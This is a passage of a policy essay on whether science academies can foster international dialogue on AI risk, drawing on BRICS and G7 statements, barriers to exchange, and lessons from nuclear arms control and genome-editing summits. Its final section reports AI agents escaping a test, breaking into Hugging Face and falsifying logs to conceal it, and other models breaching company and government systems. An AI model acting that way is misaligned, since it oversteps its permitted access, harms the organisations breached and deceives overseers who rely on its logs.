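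| AI in materials and manufacturing | Support for manufacturers, including small firms, that adopt digital production | Materials research |
| AI in healthcare | AI to prepare for health emergencies | Screening and other everyday care |
| AI for climate and the environment | AI in power grids and renewable energy; a discussion paper on the green economy | Climate and weather models |
| AI in agriculture and disaster management | Nothing | Both |
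| A BRICS network for AI research and innovation | Nothing | The network |

The overlaps are loose. Electricity grids were not among the academies' five priority sectors, and the leaders also covered finance, education and intellectual property, which the academies mostly did not address. The proposed network would have been the easiest request to trace, because it had a name and the academies themselves would have run it.

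The declaration's main sentence on AI, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), is closer to the academies' general outlook. The leaders wanted cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, save energy, promote science, develop trustworthy systems and reduce risks, with the Global South particularly in mind. But the academies began discussing their draft in June, and the BRICS foreign ministers had already called for more accessible AI resources in mid-May (The Mainstream, *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, 2026). An even earlier source is the AI Impact Summit that India held in February, where 88 countries endorsed a declaration whose seven pillars included wider access to AI resources, trusted systems, economic growth and science (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

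The academies may also have borrowed some of their language from governments. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders wrote that global governance of AI must operate under national regulatory frameworks, respect sovereignty and serve development. A year later the academies referred to national particularities and sovereign interests. Diplomats from these countries use such language all the time, so the academies need not have copied it from that statement, but the ideas were hardly new to their governments.

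The academies also had a lot of competition for the leaders' attention. In *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders welcomed more than four hundred BRICS meetings in thirty Indian cities that year. They named several bodies, and The Tribune's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for stronger people-to-people ties* (2026) lists among them the Academic Forum, the Think Tank Council and a meeting of the deans of diplomatic academies, but not the science academies' forum.

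### Has anyone said that an academy changed a decision?

At the launch of the IAP study, Mohamed Hassan, president of the Sudanese National Academy of Sciences, asked whether governments had taken up the academies' recommendations. Stephanie Burton, a South African member of the IAP's board, replied that discussions of biodiversity and the bioeconomy had influenced her government's priorities. Ruth Cooper of the Royal Society said that British government communiqués had included some S7 recommendations.

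These answers deserve some weight, because both women know the process firsthand. But both spoke for the academies' side, and the InterAcademy Partnership's summary doesn't identify the recommendations, the communiqués or the decisions. Neither example was about AI. No sherpa or minister seems to have said publicly that an academy statement changed a decision on AI, and no published research on the S7 or S20 seems to document such a case.

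That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because sherpas negotiate in private and seldom explain where a sentence came from. An official who has read an academy's warning may also recognise the problem more quickly a year later without remembering why. Such influence would be real but nearly impossible to find in a declaration. Researchers could find it much more easily through interviews, since each G7 government has only one sherpa and a small staff. They could ask former sherpas and staff which academy statements they read and whether they changed a line because of them.

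## Politics, security rules and money as limits on exchange

Academies can write joint advice on AI only if they are willing to meet and someone funds the work. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine, the rivalry between the United States and China, and US federal budget cuts have made academies less willing to meet and funding harder to find. Academies, universities and individual scientists have mostly cut contacts by choice, sometimes on principle and sometimes to avoid trouble. The law seldom forbids them to meet.

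### Who broke with the Russian academy

On 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European federation of academies, ALLEA, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. ALLEA (2022) cited the moral outrage of the academic community and said that the two academies' ability to act independently of their governments "has come into question". Its board aimed the suspension at the institutions, not at individual scientists. Academia Europaea fully supported the suspension (*ALLEA suspends the Russian and Belorussian Academies*, 2022). That July, the International Geographical Union (2022) expelled Russia's national committee but invited Russian geographers to keep taking part as individuals.

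The Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei condemned the invasion but wanted ALLEA's general assembly to discuss any suspension. It pointed out that several hundred Russian scientists, many of them academy members, had publicly blamed Russia for the war. It also argued that nobody had imposed such serious sanctions on academies behind the Iron Curtain. That comparison somewhat understates Cold War tensions, since the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy in 1980, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

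The worldwide bodies mostly kept their Russian members. In April 2022 the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine (2022) asked the International Science Council (ISC) to suspend the Russian academy. The International Science Council (2022) had already expressed dismay at the war, and it described science as a platform for dialogue even in wartime. Three years into the war, the Ukrainian economist Oleksii Plastun found that Russian institutions were still active members of the ISC and most other reputable international science organisations. Ukraine's academy left the International Association of Academies of Sciences, which it had helped create, after asking it to condemn the invasion, according to Poltava Polytechnic's *NAS of Ukraine leaves the International Association of Academies of Sciences*.

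In May 2026 ALLEA (2026) renewed its support for the Ukrainian academy in an appeal that does not mention the Russian academy's membership. Two months later the Russian academy endorsed the BRICS academies' statement on AI, and it had endorsed the S20's climate statement the year before. It therefore still takes part in two of the forums that advise governments on AI. It has probably lost access to smaller, franker meetings, because no Western academy seems to have held a workshop on AI with it since the invasion.

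Even some Chinese partners may have stopped working with Russian scientists for a while after the invasion of Ukraine. Chen's *Leading Russian scientist says Chinese have stopped cooperating after Ukraine invasion* reported that Alexander Sergeev, then the Russian academy's president, complained that Chinese researchers had "pressed pause" without explanation. Some Chinese scientists replied that nobody had told them to stop.

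### AI and the US–China science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations. Government agencies make their own arrangements under this agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 smaller agreements, in fields such as farming, health, energy and nuclear fusion. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it on 13 December for five years.

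The renewed agreement is much narrower. The State Department announced that it covers only basic research and excludes work on developing "critical and emerging technologies" (McKenzie, 2024). The Chinese side understood these technologies to include AI. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists AI among the excluded fields, and climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality among those that remain.

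The NAS can still discuss AI with CAS, because it is a private body and the agreement now covers only work between the two governments. But academies have lost some political protection for such contacts. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, earlier versions encouraged cooperation outside government, and Chinese officials had read them as support for scientific contacts in general. A Chinese institute seeking its superiors' approval to meet with Americans can no longer cite that language.

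Travellers have less protection too. The American negotiators obtained a clause against arbitrary detention, harassment and exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. The clause covers only activities under the agreement, so an American who flies to Beijing for an academy workshop on AI probably cannot rely on it. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) criticises the exclusion of private participants because they are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad.

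Critics of the agreement argue that China has gained more from it than the United States has. The Congressional Research Service mentions more than 400 Chinese patents connected with joint projects, and China's decision in 2019 to cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. These complaints are serious for joint research, but they apply much less to discussions of AI ethics or loss of control, which produce no patents and need no samples. They matter more if the participants want to compare methods for testing dangerous capabilities, since a good test can reveal how advanced a country's developers are.

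The Chinese and US governments do talk about AI risk elsewhere. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### What the law forbids and what people avoid

Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The rules exempt published information and the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, so workshop participants may discuss published work on AI safety, even with staff of an institute on the American trade blacklist. But they could break the law by describing unpublished details of how to make an advanced chip. British export controls also exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

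China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder to work with Chinese data, as CSIS notes, but a workshop that shares no data largely avoids this problem. Researchers at Chinese state institutes still usually need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work, and China's secrecy rules are broad enough that a speaker may not know in advance which remarks are safe.

American rules on research money work differently from export law. In July 2026, the Pentagon's Section 1286 list named 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Pentagon is not allowed to fund basic research that involves collaboration with any of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). A university may still talk to a listed institution but risks losing defence money if it does research with one. A two-day discussion that the Pentagon does not fund should fall well outside this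 rule.

Universities go further than the rule requires. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced the results of security audits at 30 universities, which had taken more than 80 actions to end relationships. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026) reprints the announcement, in which officials acknowledged, without giving a number, that some were "precautionary terminations" involving institutions that were not on the list. They praised seven universities for going "above and beyond" and warned that those with weak security could lose public money. An administrator who reads this has much more reason to cancel a harmless meeting than to defend it.

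Disclosure rules add to the caution. The Vanguard USA reported that Ohio State University agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million over allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on federally funded projects. The alleged offence was failing to disclose the ties, but a scientist who hears about the settlement may decide to avoid such ties altogether.

Chinese caution can come from the government. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Such advice can keep Chinese participants away from a workshop even if it is not law.

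The InterAcademy Partnership's *Summaries of Sessions and Side Events* reports that Robbert Dijkgraaf, then president-elect of the ISC, told academies in Cairo in December 2025 that scientific collaboration was "worse than at the height of the Cold War". That is hard to accept for American and Chinese science. Joint papers by scientists in the two countries have declined since 2018, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that Americans still wrote more papers with Chinese colleagues than with partners in countries such as Germany, Japan or Britain. American and Soviet scientists never collaborated on a similar scale.

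Dijkgraaf's history was weaker than his advice, which was that scientists should resist self-censorship and talk plainly with governments and intelligence agencies about the risks and benefits of working together. In 2021, Britain announced a government team to advise universities on such questions. An academy could, for example, show officials its agenda before inviting anyone. The officials' reply would not remove every risk, but it would show participants which of their fears had a legal basis.

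### Money and threats in Washington

The National Academies, which unite the NAS with the American academies of engineering and medicine, had money problems before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, with deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023 (Wadman, 2025, *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*). In 2025 the government cancelled more than 50 contracts with the National Research Council, the operating arm of the NAS, and the council cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged its five divisions into two centres (Zhang, 2026, *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*).

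The Research Council's total spending fell by 8% that year, from $205 million to $189 million. Spending on its own work, including staff and committee meetings, fell by 14%, while the grants and fellowships it passes on to others grew. Policy dialogues depend on spending on the Council's own work, because staff find the speakers, book the rooms and write the note. The figures are only a rough guide to the effect of the cancellations, because federal awards often last several years. The NAS still ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, partly because it collected almost four times as much in members' dues as the year before.

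The political threat became acute in 2026, in a dispute over climate science. The Academies had helped produce a scientific manual for judges, and Republican attorneys general complained that its chapter on climate science favoured people suing oil companies. The federal courts' education agency removed the chapter in January, but the Academies kept it on their website. On 19 July Trump ordered officials to investigate the Academies for possible debarment, which would shut them out of new federal contracts and grants. On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down and announced a review of how they had produced it (Clark, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, 2026). They stressed that the review did not concern the validity of climate science. The dispute was still going on in late September (Federal News Network, *A dispute involving the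 National Academies*, 2026).

Randy Schekman, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who chairs one of the Academies' current studies, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks".

At least some of the Academies' international work has survived. The National Academies' *Office of International Networks, Cooperation, and Security* page reports a fellowship on climate and the environment with Indian institutes of technology, which began with an agreement in September 2026. It also reports that a fund for Ukrainian science is setting up a centre in formval verification, which will train people in skills that the G7 academies' proposed safety guarantees would require. None of the recent announcements concerns China, though a news page is not a complete list of programmes. The published accounts do not separate international spending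 from the rest, so it is unclear how many dialogues the cuts have prevented.

Fear of further cuts may affect AI dialogue more than the lost contracts do. The NAS will lead the choice of subjects for the G7 academies in 2027, when it will badly need allies in the government. The Academies withdrew a chapter on climate science, even if only for a review, so the NAS may hesitate to sign a statement that mentions loss of control of AI, where the evidence is less settled.

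### The Ottawa Declaration and other academies under pressure

The G7 academies addressed these pressures in the Ottawa Declaration of 2 June 2025, two weeks before the leaders' summit in Canada. *Empowering Science* (2025), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, says they had never issued a statement like it. Alain-G. Gagnon, then president of the Royal Society of Canada, initiated it after the American government made large changes to research funding, and the NAS signed it with the others. The academies asked for support for research security as well as academic freedom and institutional autonomy, so they evidently accept that governments may restrict some exchange. Academic freedom and research security can still conflict, for example when a security office advises against inviting a speaker from China.

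Another signatory, the Science Council of Japan, has also clashed with its government. In 2020 prime minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars the council had nominated as members. A law passed in 2025 turned the council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government presented this as greater independence, but the prime minister appoints the corporation's auditors, and many Japanese scholars opposed the law. In Hungary, the government took away the national academy's research institutes in 2019.

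These cases differ a lot in severity, and none was about AI. But they suggest that academies outside authoritarian countries may also have to be careful about what they say.

### Does a state academy just repeat its government's line?

Sceptics object that talking to a state academy amounts to talking to its government. They say its delegates cannot contradict official policy, so foreign scientists learn only what they could read in a ministry's press release, and the meetings make the policy look scientific. Supporters reply that the academy's closeness to government makes the meetings useful, because a delegate who works for a state body may be able to pass a warning on to officials, which an independent professor often cannot.

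The Russian academy's conduct in 2022 supports much of the objection. In March the leadership of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2022) called the invasion an "acute military conflict", asked for a ceasefire and named no aggressor. According to MEMRI's *Russian Academy Of Sciences Tries To Tread A Fine Line* (2022), Sergeev told members in June that the academy was a state organisation and that they should sign political petitions as physicists or chemists, without their academy titles.

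But Sergeev also publicly opposed the "hotheads" who wanted to cut ties with unfriendly countries, and warned the government that scientists would emigrate. The academy's members went further. A nationalist columnist complained, in an attack that MEMRI translated, that they had just elected five signatories of an anti-war letter as full academicians. That September Sergeev withdrew from the election for the academy's next president, saying he had no choice. The government would hardly have needed to pressure an academy that simply repeated its line, so the official statement did not reliably show what the members thought.

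There is less evidence on AI. CAS delegates explained the benefits of health tracking in 2020, argued for human-centred AI in 2024, and asked for shared benchmarks and open-source infrastructure in 2026. These positions all fit Chinese policy, and there is no public record of a CAS delegate contradicting the government about AI. That doesn't prove the delegates were repeating instructions, since engineers anywhere might ask for better benchmarks. Yi Zeng's hope that AI will become a compassionate partner in society sounds much more like his own research than a government brief. The NAS can be careful too, as when it left the Paris Agreement out of its press release on the Arctic.

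The evidence supports only half of this reply. When CAS asks for shared evaluation, a foreign scientist can reasonably guess that officials in Beijing would tolerate it, which a private scholar's enthusiasm would not show. This is useful to know before proposing joint tests. But the reply also depends on messages from the workshop reaching the government, and no public document shows a CAS delegate taking a foreign colleague's worry about AI to Chinese officials.

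Anonymous notes, like the one on the 2020 dialogue, make both claims harder to check. Publishing names, as the Austrian-led study did for many of its speakers, would make them easier to check, but it would also give state employees with unwelcome opinions a good reason to keep quiet.

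## Lessons from academy work on nuclear arms and genome editing

Once top-secret minutes of the Soviet Communist Party leadership, now public in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), show how much freedom a state academy's delegates had. In December 1980 the leadership agreed that the Soviet Academy of Sciences could hold preliminary talks with the NAS in Moscow on nuclear arms. But the academy had to clear its delegates' names and instructions with the foreign ministry and the party's science department, then submit them for approval.

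The talks that followed lasted for decades. Several academies also worked for years on human genome editing, starting in 2015. Academies haven't yet committed to AI for that long, so these two cases are the best evidence of what they could achieve if they did.

### A committee for talking to the other side

The NAS set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, just after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The NAS had already suspended joint seminars over Sakharov's exile. It kept the suspension until 1985 but exempted CISAC's arms talks because it considered them too important to stop, according to the National Academies' *U.S.–Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation*. The European academies made no such exception when they suspended the Russian academy in 2022.

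The party had approved preliminary talks for January 1981, but according to the American history, the exploratory meeting took place in June of that year. The first full meeting was held in private in January 1982, and the two sides had met 30 times by 2004.

CISAC began with 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology. It includes scientists, policy specialists and military experts, and public and private sponsors fund its work, according to the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*. Its members rotate more slowly than those of the NAS's other standing committees. The physicist Richard Garwin explained that members needed the extra time to build trust with the other side, according to *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security*, a symposium account written by the committee's director (Lowenthal, 2011).

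Some members also held senior government posts. William Perry, who attended in the 1980s, had been a senior Pentagon official and later became Secretary of Defense. Rose Gottemoeller, another former member, was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Such people know whom to brief, and briefings were part of the plan from the start. The Soviet academy told the Communist Party that the Americans wanted scientists to pass recommendations to their own governments "without giving them excessive publicity". Privacy probably made the briefings franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what officials heard or whether they acted on it.

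The committee added talks with China in 1988 and with India about ten years later. Its Chinese partner for the nuclear talks is the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which belongs to an association for peace and disarmament, rather than CAS. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* describes talks with China's nuclear weapons establishment and, on cyber security, with military institutes. The NAS evidently looked for people who knew about the weapons, whether or not they belonged to an academy.

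### What the arms talks achieved

Perry recalled that for several years the Soviet delegates followed a tight, bellicose script from the Kremlin, as a sceptic would expect. Around 1987 he heard them disagree with one another for the first time, more than they disagreed with the Americans, and he concluded that the Soviet Union's new openness was real. That openness came from Mikhail Gorbachev, not from the talks. But people who had sat through years of the script were well placed to notice when the delegates abandoned it, and the NAS would have missed this if it had given up on the talks in 1985.

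Scientists from the two countries also did technical work that governments could use. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate would not approve it, partly because some Soviet tests looked too big. They looked too big in part because the soft rock at the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of a blast than the hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet bomb of the same size shook the ground harder. In 1988 each side measured explosions at the other's site. Their scientists then spent two months in Geneva going through every possible error, which the Soviet weapons scientist Evgeniy Avrorin considered the most important part. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

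A year after those tests, the Soviet Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took radiation detectors to a Soviet warship carrying a real nuclear warhead to find out whether inspectors could verify a limit on such weapons at sea. Only the nearest detectors, on the ship and in a helicopter, picked up the warhead. Soviet scientists had worried that the readings would reveal the warhead's design, so their chief weapons designer supervised in person. He confirmed that the detectors could show a warhead was present without revealing how it worked. Inspectors of AI systems have a similar problem, since they would need to check facts about a model that its owner wants to keep secret.

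CISAC was not responsible for either experiment. Governments ran the one in 1988, and the Soviet Academy's partner in 1989 was a campaigning organisation. In 1964, before CISAC existed, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race. According to von Hippel's *Arms control physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, one of them a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, then helped to change their government's mind. The two countries limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, but the United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw.

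CISAC's most traceable effect is much smaller. The committee and its Chinese partner published the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which defines about 1,000 terms and draws on 20 years of discussions. The National Academies say this work led the governments of the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain to produce a glossary, which they delivered to a UN conference on nuclear weapons in 2015. This is the academies' own account, but it is plausible because China led the governments' working group.

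Two decades of meetings produced a dictionary, though the conference ended without an agreed text. The dictionary is useful because translation causes real trouble in this field. For example, the usual Chinese term for deterrence can also cover forcing an opponent to do something, which Americans consider a different and more aggressive policy. The G7 academies had the same kind of problem in 2024, when the Japanese translation of their AI statement turned "formal" safety guarantees into official ones. A shared glossary would probably have caught this. Unofficial talks on military AI have already produced parallel glossaries of AI terms.

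The clearest failure concerns the treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions. CISAC has published a study of the treaty, and its members had worked with Russian colleagues for years on detecting secret tests. The US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. At the 2011 symposium, three participants from the two countries described the remaining obstacles as political and logistical, and the Russian seismologist Viktor Firsov said he was surprised at America's success in "chasing itself up a tree". But C. Paul Robinson, an American veteran of the 1988 experiment, still thought nobody could verify the ban. Because even people who had done the measurements together disagreed, senators who opposed the treaty had little trouble finding an expert to support their position.

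The committee also could not stop the wider decline of arms control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) estimated that China had about 600 warheads and would have 1,000 by 2030. The last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and in October 2025 President Trump ordered new nuclear weapons tests.

CISAC does not seem to have taken up AI, at least in public. Neither its general description nor its list of dialogue topics mentions it. The closest topic is cyber security, which CISAC discusses with all three countries. AI may well have come up in closed meetings, and Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) shows that other scientists who work on arms control are interested in it. Still, the NAS apparently hasn't publicly asked CISAC to work on AI, even though the committee has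 decades of experience talking to Chinese military experts.

### The G7 academies on nuclear arms

The G7 academies had written joint statements for almost 20 years before they chose nuclear arms control as a topic in 2024. The Lincei academy proposed it. *Science academies encourage G7 leaders to prioritize nuclear arms control* (Means, 2024) gives the war in Ukraine and Vladimir Putin's talk of using nuclear weapons as the main reasons. On 12 April the academies handed their drafts to Elisabetta Belloni, the Italian sherpa.

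Science 7's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) is strongest on the effects of a nuclear war, where the academies could draw on thousands of technical papers and carefully separated what is established from what is uncertain. They wrote that even a war between countries with smaller arsenals could kill up to hundreds of millions of people early on. Soot from the fires could then block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, though they acknowledged that nobody knows how much soot would reach the stratosphere or how long it would stay there.

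The academies' request was much weaker. They asked the G7 leaders to "once more reaffirm" their commitment to a world without nuclear weapons and to take the necessary steps. The leaders had already declared that commitment in Hiroshima the year before. The academies explained that treaties with limits and inspections are the main way to reduce arsenals, but did not propose a particular treaty or a joint project on verification. A committee of the NAS, one of the signatories, had worked on such projects since the 1980s. The academies also said nothing about AI in nuclear command systems, although they delivered a statement on AI in the same round.

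The Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei later supported a UN resolution to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war.

### The genome editing summits

By 2015, a technique called CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy to change DNA in living cells. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but changes to an embryo, egg or sperm cell are heritable, meaning the resulting child can pass them on, and they are hard to undo. Academies convened three international summits on the subject, and each ended with a statement by the organising committee.

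| Summit | Convening academies | Committee's position on heritable editing in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, December 2015 | NAS, US National Academy of Medicine, Royal Society, CAS | Irresponsible unless it is safe and there is broad agreement in society |
| Hong Kong, November 2018 | NAS, US National Academy of Medicine, Royal Society, Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong | Still irresponsible, but time to define a path towards trials |
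| London, March 2023 | Royal Society, UK Academy of Medical Sciences, NAS, US National Academy of Medicine, The World Academy of Sciences | "Unacceptable at this time" |

CAS helped to convene only the first summit. It withdrew from the second months in advance, but this became public only the day before the meeting, according to the Sanger Institute (2018), a British genetics laboratory. No public explanation seems to exist. Duanqing Pei, who headed a CAS institute in Guangzhou, stayed on the organising committee, so the summit kept its link to Chinese scientists.

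The 2015 committee asked the four academies to create a permanent international forum to advise governments and help harmonise their rules (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015). The academies' presidents welcomed the idea, but three years later the committee in Hong Kong was still asking for such a forum. In the meantime, the academies had published reports and planned another summit, but they had not created a body that met regularly and could deal with problems as they arose.

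Such a body might have been useful in the autumn of 2018. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and just before the Hong Kong summit, news broke that twin girls had been born. Some of the summit's organisers had heard rumours of the plan about a month earlier, according to Greely's *Book Excerpt from CRISPR People*. He Jiankui had told one of them, Matthew Porteus of Stanford University, about it directly, according to the headline of Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This*. The organisers invited He Jiankui to speak partly because of the rumours, but they did not know that the babies had already been born.

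The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment as irresponsible and criticised its weak medical justification, poor study design, failure to protect participants, and secrecy. *Researcher reveals more details on human embryo gene editing* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2018) reported that David Baltimore, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist who chaired the committee, called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists. He was right, because the 2015 statement had set out what scientists should not do but had given people who heard of a violation nobody to report it to.

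The committee also relaxed its position slightly at the same meeting. In 2015 it had demanded broad agreement in society before any clinical use. Its 2018 conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and attention to effects on society, but not broad agreement. The timing was at least awkward, because the committee announced a path towards trials days after the first reckless trial. Supporters could reply that a vague prohibition had just failed, and that exact conditions would make the next violation easier to recognise.

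### From principles to criteria

In September 2020, an international commission convened by the two US academies and the Royal Society, with members from ten countries, published the exact conditions. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) sets out which uses could come first and what evidence they would need, and leaves each country to decide whether to allow heritable editing at all.

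The first uses would be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and doctors could change the harmful variant only to a common, harmless one. The parents would need to have no other good way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Two parents with the same recessive disease would meet this condition, because all their embryos will have the disease. Most other couples can have their embryos tested and pick a healthy one, so they would qualify only if they could expect at most 25% of their embryos to be healthy and had already tried testing at least once without success. Doctors would also have to avoid editing healthy embryos, so that no child bears the risks without a possible benefit.

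The commission was just as specific about safety. Edited embryos should have no more new mutations than comparable unedited ones, and no mixture of edited and unedited cells. They should have the wrong number of chromosomes no more often than embryos in ordinary fertility treatment. The commission said nobody could yet meet these standards. It wanted an international panel to keep reviewing the evidence, and a separate international body to assess each new class of use before any country moved on to it. It also proposed a way for researchers to report suspicious work in any country, which had been missing in 2018.

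The G7 academies' 2024 demand for formal safety guarantees for AI included no such detail, although the NAS and the Royal Society helped produce both documents. The difference probably has more to do with time and staff than with courage. A commission writing a long report can work out what "safe" means, but a short statement has room only for the demand.

Publishing conditions carries a danger, however, because people can cite a report in their favor without meeting the conditions it sets. He Jiankui reportedly cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his embryo-editing experiment, although he met hardly any of its strict conditions for any future trial. A company that wanted to release a risky AI system could just as easily quote only the encouraging parts of an academy's criteria.

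### What regulators adopted

Most of the important laws do not seem to have come from the academies. Heritable editing was already effectively banned in the United States and most of Europe by 2018, according to Sentinel Colorado, a local newspaper. The American ban works through a budget law that bars the drug regulator from considering trials of it. Congress passed the law two weeks after the Washington summit, but a House committee had drafted it that June, so the summit can't have inspired the ban.

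China had only ministry guidelines in 2018. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China proposed new rules, as The Scientist reported. Since March 2021 its criminal law has explicitly covered the implantation of edited embryos. The scandal explains the change in the law much better than any academy's recommendation does.

The best evidence of the academies' influence comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). In November 2018 the Hong Kong committee asked for an international registry of planned and ongoing experiments. A new WHO panel asked for a registry the following March, and the WHO started one that year. The request was specific, and the academies made it first. Robin Lovell-Badge and Alta Charo, who had helped to organise the Hong Kong summit, sat on the WHO panel and carried the request from one body to the other. In 2021 the panel also recommended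 a confidential way to report dangerous research, much as the commission had. But the scientific review panel that the commission proposed does not seem to exist.

It is harder to say whether the academies prevented any births of gene-edited babies. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) repeated that the safety standards had not been met and that rules for responsible use were not in place, and no births from other projects had come to light by then. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry cited the WHO and called such work premature, a position the academies had helped to make respectable. But most scientists had other good reasons to hold back, including the law, the risk to their careers and a technique that did not work well enough.

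### How far the comparison with AI holds

The arms control committee had several advantages that academy work on AI lacks. It was permanent, so nobody had to raise money and find members again whenever relations got worse. Its members met the same people repeatedly, discussed questions that could be answered by measurement, and knew officials who would listen. The genome academies had repeated summits and, for a while, a commission that dealt with technical detail. But they had no permanent committee, and the lack of one mattered more than the quality of their statements when the rumours about He Jiankui reached the organisers. The AI workshops of 2019 and 2020 were one-off meetings with no staff to continue the work, though some participants knew officials.

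An academy could copy these arrangements more easily than the circumstances behind them. States owned the nuclear weapons and employed the people who designed them, so a government that wanted to cooperate could send a warship and its chief designer. Most frontier AI models, however, belong to companies, whose researchers sign confidentiality agreements and whose rivals would want to know how the models work. Even if the NAS and CAS agreed on a perfect inspection method, they would have no model to inspect unless a company volunteered one or a government forced it to provide one.

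AI is also harder to measure than nuclear tests. Seismometers can pick up a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can spot a big data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do. Someone can also copy a finished model onto a few disks. The scientists of 1988 agreed on what to measure, the size of an explosion, whereas AI researchers still argue about how to test whether a system would resist human control.

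Genome editing is a better comparison for AI than nuclear arms in one way, because a small group can do harm with either technology without a government's help. But in 2018 most genome-editing expertise was in universities and hospitals, where scientists depend on grants, journals, ethics committees and the good opinion of colleagues. Academy members have a lot of influence over all of these. An AI company can do without such support, since its money comes from investors and customers, who mostly reward it for releasing better products. Genome editing is also becoming more commercial. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so academies may soon find out how well their norms work on companies.

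The staged criteria are also difficult to apply to AI. A doctor edits one embryo for one couple, so a regulator can begin with the few families who have no alternative. A company usually releases a general AI model to millions of people, so uses as different as homework, medical questions and computer attacks begin at about the same time. Stages would make more sense for specific powers given to AI systems, such as running laboratory equipment or controlling part of an electricity grid. An academy could specify what evidence is needed before a system receives each new power, and who should check that evidence.

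Speed is the hardest problem. The Soviet delegates took about five years to disagree with one another in front of the Americans, and the nuclear glossary took 20 years of talks with China. The genome commission published its criteria almost two years after the twins' birth became public. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so an AI committee would have to publish early, revise often, and have its members and contacts in place before the first serious accident.

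## What academies add to other channels on AI risk

Several AI accidents became public from July 2026, and academies had no AI committee. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that Anthropic's model Claude breached three companies' systems after a configuration error gave it internet access during testing. Meta disclosed a similar case, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

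*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that an open model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped people contain the agents at Hugging Face. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University and takes part in unofficial talks with Americans on AI.

### Who responded to the incidents

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of AI systems before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China joined them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and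 other nations in call for control*. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign.

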